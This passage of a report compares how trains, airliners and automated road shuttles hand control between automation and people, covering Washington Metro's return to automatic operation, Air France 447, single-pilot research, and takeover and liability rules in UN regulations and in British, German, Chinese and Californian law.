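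The operator of the train in front had been driving manually, against the rules for the rush hour, because he did not trust the automation to stop at the right place along the platform. He cited a rule that gave train operators "the ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety. The NTSB replied that such rules let staff depart from a procedure only in unusual circumstances, when following it would create a risk. The operator had inferred from his responsibility for passengers that he had the authority to drive manually. The argument about the Las Vegas attendant relies on the same inference, but the operator had no hazard to justify it.

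The detection failure affected manual and automatic trains alike, so his choice of mode did not cause it. His slow speed helped to leave the train inside the faulty section, though the NTSB noted that congestion could have slowed an automatic train there too.

### Washington's return to automatic trains

After the crash, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) ordered operators to drive every train manually until it could be sure that the train control system was reliable. The faulty track equipment still controlled the distance between trains, but a train would no longer accelerate by itself when that equipment sent it the wrong command.

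The change lasted about 16 years. Automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the rest of the network by June 2025. *Automatic Train Operations Update*, a WMATA presentation (Sundaram, 2025), gives safety as one reason for the return. Between mid-December and early June, no automatic train on the Red Line ran through a red signal, while manually driven trains on other lines did so three times. WMATA also expected to save about $7 million a year.

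Trips became faster too, although automation may not be the only reason. WMATA also raised the top speed to the original 75 mph (121 km/h), according to WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*.

The trains have overrun stations more often under automatic operation. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) counts 538 station overruns from January to late October 2025, when most trains were automatic. There were 111 in the same months of 2024, when most were manual. In spring 2025 the commission, which regulates the network, said that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025).

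Overruns are still rare. Sundaram reports that Red Line trains stopped at the correct marker at 99.98 per cent of more than a million stops. Overruns are also usually less dangerous than running through a red signal, which can end in a collision. If both sets of figures are right, WMATA has accepted more small errors in exchange for fewer serious ones. Overruns may still be increasing. WMATA (2026) reports an average of 7.5 a day, compared with fewer than two a day in the regulator's 2025 count, although the two bodies may count them differently.

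Some overruns came from a "station stop cancel" button, which let operators override the automatic stop and could send the train past the platform if pressed by mistake. WMATA disabled the button on its older trains in May 2025, and the regulator required it to do the same on the newer ones as a condition of extending automatic operation to the last three lines. Operators kept other controls, including a restart button. When a train stopped with an error during a test run in November 2025, the operator pressed that button, which sent the train into the station at about 5 mph (8 km/h).

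Operators must complete training in automatic operation and carry a sticker on their badges to prove it, according to WMSC's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025). WMATA still has them drive manually in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line, The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports.

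A driver may most need recent practice in those conditions. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 12 red-signal overruns in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. WMATA reports that none have happened in automatic mode, which would mean that a person was driving each time. Fading skills could explain the increase, but so could more trips in difficult conditions, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

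WMATA now wants to run Red Line trains without operators. In April 2026 its board approved a $913 million plan that includes new signalling and platform walls whose doors open with the train's. Automated service could begin by 2032 if the federal government helps to pay, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. The walls would keep people off the track at stations, so the train would depend less on someone at the front to spot them.

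### Who has the last word in a cockpit?

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and give them "final authority" over its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the situation requires. Legally, the pilot's authority matches their responsibility, as Flemisch's principle requires, but the aircraft's computers may still block a command.

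Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. Airbus has given its airliners hard limits since the A320 of the 1980s. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees, putting more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity on the structure, or stalling the aircraft. Boeing gave its 777 soft limits. The controls become heavier near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

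A hard limit helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because they can pull back fully at once without fear of stalling. Soft limits let a pilot exceed what the designers allowed when that is the best way out. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of a dive at about five times the force of gravity. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. Supporters of soft limits cite this case, but hard limits on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling into the dive.

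Hard limits also depend on correct data. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down during level flight to prevent a stall that was not happening. When the captain pulled back on his control stick, the aircraft at first did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. Shuttle software that can override the attendant's steering is also vulnerable to false data.

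### Air France 447: a sudden handover

A trained crew can fail after a sudden handover even with full controls and several minutes to respond, as happened in the Air France crash of June 2009. The timing comes from the BEA, the French accident investigators.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ice has blocked the airspeed sensors, and a co-pilot takes control |
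| 46 s | A stall warning sounds and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the Atlantic |

When the autopilot disconnected, the A330 was flying level at about 35,000 feet (10,700 metres). The standard response to unreliable airspeed readings was to hold a set nose angle and engine power. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, all within about a minute.

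The loss of airspeed data had also switched off the hard limit that normally prevents a stall, so the crew lost the autopilot and the protection against their own mistakes at the same moment. The DLR has a similar problem when its signalling fails, but it can slow its trains to 20 km/h, whereas an airliner has to keep flying fast.

The warnings may have confused the crew further. At very low speeds, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

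Neither co-pilot had practised flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They were qualified and had passed their regular checks, but those checks had not covered the situation they met.

### Could one pilot do the work of two?

Airlines, like bus companies, could save money with fewer staff aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into two ways of doing this: having one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and having only one pilot for the whole flight.

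A group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR carried out the study, according to FLYER. In its June 2025 report, quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the group concluded that, with current cockpits, the safety of one pilot compared with two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology cannot adequately reduce, including illness, drowsiness and the lack of a colleague to catch mistakes.

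AFM's headline overstates the study, which found that nobody could yet show the arrangements to be equally safe, not that they are dangerous. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload and monitor their health, among other things, before it reconsiders the cruise arrangement.

The crash of Air France 447 suggests how hard it would be to rely on a resting pilot. The captain returned to the cockpit in just over 90 seconds, but by then the aircraft had stalled and he had to work out why from confusing instruments. But the crash also weakens the case for a second person, because two pilots were at the controls throughout and neither corrected the mistake in time.

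Uber removed the second person from its test cars without first showing that one person could do both jobs safely. EASA has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove somebody.

### How much of this applies to roads?

| | Automatic train | Airliner in cruise | Low-speed shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | Minutes once stopped, but seconds if the signalling fails unnoticed | Often minutes, sometimes less than one | Seconds when moving, often longer when stopped |
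| Is stopping safe? | Usually | Impossible | Often, but not in front of traffic or on a rail crossing |
| Path | Fixed by the rails | Open air, with controllers keeping aircraft apart | A street shared with people and vehicles |
| Regular practice | Varies with how often the automation fails | Simulator checks, typically every six months | Varies widely |

The DLR's rules for stopped trains would suit many shuttles, because the attendant on a stopped shuttle usually has time to call the control centre before moving off. An operator could also copy the DLR's decision to send the attendant to the front when trouble is likely, such as during heavy rain or roadworks, instead of expecting them to be ready all day.

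The protection that stays on while a DLR attendant drives would be harder to copy in a shuttle. The railway's system tracks the position of every train and the setting of the points. A shuttle has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles with its own sensors, which may be what has failed. A strict speed limit in manual mode would be easier to copy because it does not need working obstacle sensors.

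Railways also rely less on the attendant to avoid a collision. A Grade 3 attendant may be checking tickets in the middle of the train, so the signalling has to keep trains apart and the railway has to keep the track clear. Obstructions still occur, as in April 2008, when a DLR train with 59 people aboard derailed after it struck a drilling jig that someone had left on the track (RAIB, 2009). On a street, hazards such as children and cyclists appear every day, and no operator can fence them out.

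Stopping when in doubt works on railways because the signalling normally holds back the train behind. The Fort Totten collision was so deadly because the signalling failed to protect a stationary train. A shuttle that stops in traffic, however, always depends on the drivers behind it to notice.

Aviation offers the least support for giving attendants full authority at short notice. A pilot's authority comes with years of experience, a colleague who can check each decision, and regular tests. Shuttle attendants usually get much less. The Fort Totten operator trained for about nine weeks, and the experienced bus drivers in Oxfordshire trained for less than two days.

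An operator could hold simulator sessions for attendants twice a year, covering failures they seldom meet on the route. This would prepare them better than steering around parked vans, provided the sessions included the right failures. Air France's co-pilots also had regular simulator training, but it had not prepared them for the failure they faced.

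## What do the rules require of the person aboard?

Railways and airlines train the people who take over from automation and write detailed procedures for them. On public roads, lawmakers decide much of this. They may require somebody to be aboard, to be able to stop the vehicle, to be able to drive it, or to be responsible for what it does. A law can impose some of these requirements without the others. For example, a German supervisor can stop an automated shuttle from an office, while a Californian test driver has to sit at the wheel.

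| Place and vehicle | Must someone be aboard? | Must a person be able to stop it? | Must a person be able to drive it? | Who mainly answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, if the system can hand over to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company behind the system, until the time for a handover runs out |
| Britain, if it never hands over | No | Not from inside | No | That company and a licensed operator |
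| Germany, autonomous vehicle | No | Yes, from anywhere | No | The vehicle's keeper |
| California, testing with a driver | Yes, in the driver's seat | Yes | Yes, immediately | The test driver, for traffic offences |
| California, driverless | No | Not from inside | No | The manufacturer |
| China, automated bus | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an emergency | Depends on local rules |
| China, fully automated taxi | No, if a remote operator supervises it | Depends on local rules | No | Depends on local rules |

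The British rows describe the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government planned to bring its main provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

### Must anyone be aboard?

California's rules depend on the permit. A company that tests with a driver must have a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the vehicle and can take over immediately. An attendant who sits among the passengers and has a stop button would not meet that requirement. To leave the driver's seat empty, the company needs a driverless permit, which requires a communication link to remote staff. The company may still put an attendant aboard under that permit, but the state does not require the attendant to be able to drive.

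Beijing let companies remove the safety operator in stages. From 2022, permits in its pilot zone allowed the operator to move from the driving seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and in 2023 out of the car. At each stage the operator could see less of the road and reach fewer controls, so the software had to drive with less human help.

China's national guidance is stricter for buses. The Ministry of Transport's guidance of December 2023 calls for every automated bus to carry a driver or safety operator who can take over in an emergency. An attendant with only a stop button probably could not do that. A fully automated taxi may use a remote operator instead, in designated areas and with the city government's consent, but each operator may supervise at most three vehicles.

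Germany lets an approved autonomous vehicle run empty. While a company is still testing one, however, it must have a supervisor on the spot.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 is the clearest example of a rule that requires somebody to be able to drive. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

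The driver must stay in the driving seat with the belt fastened. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues what the regulation calls a "transition demand". It also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens, according to the copy of the regulation published by the industry service MarkLines. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting to do so.

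The timing of the request depends on the reason for it. Before a planned event, such as the end of a permitted stretch of motorway, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's usual ceiling for this kind of stop, takes another 163 metres. The system would therefore have to issue the request at least 524 metres before the motorway section ends.

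If the problem is unexpected, such as missing lane markings, the system must signal the person aboard to take over as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits and may slow down.

There are two main exceptions. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may begin its stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

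The 10 seconds therefore limit how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver to take over, but do not guarantee the driver 10 seconds before a hazard. In the laboratory, drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, though one under no time pressure took 25.7. If the driver takes too long, the regulation requires the car to stop itself.

Regulation 157 does not apply to a shuttle on a town street. An operator could still copy its sequence of requesting a takeover, waiting and then stopping, but stopping on a rail crossing might be the most dangerous step. The regulation's details may also have changed, because the Council of the European Union listed it among those that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum might amend in June 2026.

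### A new UN regulation that covers buses

On 24 June 2026 the same forum voted for a much broader rule, UN Regulation 185. It covers automated driving systems in cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China told the forum's working group that its own national rule builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Regulation 185 could not enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News (2026) instead expected it to take effect in about a month. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the countries object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it.

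The United States is not one of those parties. It voted for a "global technical regulation" that has the same technical content but falls under a different agreement. The vote alone does not bind American manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to bring such a text into its own law.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes the two classes of automated driving features in Regulation 185. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user. People may still be aboard, as SAE pointed out in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), but the system's response to a failure cannot depend on them.

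A shuttle with an ADSF-2 system could therefore carry an attendant who has no driving role. If the shuttle's safety depends on the attendant taking over, the manufacturer should not be able to approve the shuttle as ADSF-2.

The new rules are less specific than Regulation 157. The draft global version sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits vehicles as different as a shuttle and a motorway truck, but a regulator may find it harder to judge an argument about takeover time than to check whether a car waits 10 seconds.

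The person aboard may also have less power to intervene. Under Regulation 157 the driver can always override the system, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) mentions disabling the manual controls while the system drives as one way to prevent misuse.

Some governments want to tighten the handover rules. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted several amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A user would count as ready only if they were in a physical position to operate the driving controls and had responded appropriately to the handover. They would no longer have to touch the steering wheel. The system could also accept glances at several relevant areas instead of only one. It would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take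 control back if the vehicle became unsafe. If the user was not ready in time, the system would normally have to stop the vehicle.

Dropping the steering-wheel test fits Zeeb's finding that people usually have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic.

Under these proposals, an attendant standing in the aisle would fail the test of physical position. One with a handheld controller might pass it, but a camera aimed at a driving seat could not follow their gaze as they moved around. The same group also proposed that an ADSF-2 system begin a handover only if it can tell that the user is available, so a shuttle with a faulty cabin camera might not hand control to an attendant who was able to move it.

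Manual controls may also be useful to people other than the attendant, such as police officers. Draft guidance that Britain proposed in spring 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), deals with instructions from police. An ADSF-1 system could hand over to its fallback user. Manufacturers could also rely on remote staff or, if the vehicle has manual controls, let the officer drive.

### Supervisors who approve but do not drive

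Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of "technical supervisor". This person need not be in the vehicle and does not steer it. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the automated driving system, after which the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

The supervisor can also approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down truck. The vehicle must not carry out any instruction that would endanger people.

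This is the path approval described earlier, with a safeguard in case the approver is wrong. But a supervisor who is not aboard needs a working connection. If the connection fails, German law requires the vehicle to put itself in a minimal risk condition, but it does not require a person aboard who could then move it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, describes a similar job inside the vehicle. It remains in force in a version consolidated in March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it defines an "on-board operator" who can request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary. After an automatic stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but the system still does the driving.

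An attendant with this power could get a shuttle off a rail crossing, provided that its sensors still worked.

### Does the vehicle need driving controls?

In the United States, states regulate drivers, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. NHTSA has examined 81 of those standards for problems they may pose to automated designs, according to its *Technical Translation Research* (2025). The brake standard for cars and light trucks, for example, requires a foot pedal, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

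A manufacturer can ask for an exemption. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, but needs state and local approval before charging fares, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox's passengers ride without a person ready to take control, which Keolis had promised when it sought federal permission for the Las Vegas shuttle.

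On 26 June NHTSA also proposed to drop the requirement for manual brake controls in vehicles that have no manual driving controls. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. Their braking systems would have to take commands from equipment aboard, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on signals from outside the vehicle. The comment period ended on 27 July, and the proposal was still pending when NHTSA approved Zoox's application three days later.

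NHTSA worries that passengers could misuse driving controls, deliberately or by accident. It expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to tell the vehicle to stop, but Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* reports that the proposal sets no standard for it. A stop button could therefore be in a different place in every make of robotaxi.

The argument about misuse is weaker for a trained attendant, who has a job to lose and can keep a controller away from passengers. But US rules may discourage manufacturers from giving the attendant a controller. Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles* notes that all existing rules still apply to automated vehicles that keep manual controls. The federal definition of those controls covers equipment positioned for an occupant to steer or control speed continuously. A controller on an attendant's strap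 would probably meet this definition, but a button that only requests a stop probably would not.

A manufacturer might therefore leave out the controller to avoid having to fit a brake pedal. That would be a poor reason to stop an attendant from moving a stranded shuttle at walking pace. NHTSA could address this in the voluntary guidance it began revising in July 2026, but none of its 15 suggested chapters is specifically about staff aboard.

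### Who answers for the driving?

Britain has gone furthest in separating responsibility for driving from the person in the driving seat. Its 2024 Act followed a review that the government requested in 2018 from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature drives.

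While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The user is still responsible for duties other than driving, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. They lose their immunity if they tamper with the system.

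The user becomes responsible again when they take control, or when the time allowed after a transition demand runs out. A user who sleeps through the demand can therefore become responsible without touching the wheel. This is fair only if the demand was noticeable and the time was long enough. The Act makes both a condition of authorisation, but it does not set a minimum number of seconds.

An attendant in the aisle of a bus would not be a user-in-charge, because they are not in a position to drive. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a similar test in the existing British rules, under which a vehicle can be listed as self-driving only if it does not need an individual to monitor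 it. A company therefore cannot claim that a bus drives itself if the bus is safe only when an attendant monitors it.

Under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver remains responsible because assistance systems do not completely take over the driving, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

German law places most of the liability for a crash on the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, who must pay even when not at fault. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor. In Shenzhen, in southern China, the driver is responsible for traffic violations. If a fully automated vehicle has no driver, its owner or manager is responsible. The city's 2022 rules require any vehicle below full automation to have a driver and a manual mode, so the person responsible for its traffic violations can drive it.

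California is less consistent. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. But the state's definition of an operator includes anyone who engages the system when the driver's seat is empty. As in Nevada, an attendant who presses "start" on a shuttle with no steering wheel could be its legal operator without any means of driving it, so the definition can help to create a moral crumple zone.

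Britain's immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whom Arizona prosecuted after the Tempe crash. Uber's test car needed someone to watch the road, so she would not have been a user-in-charge under the British Act.
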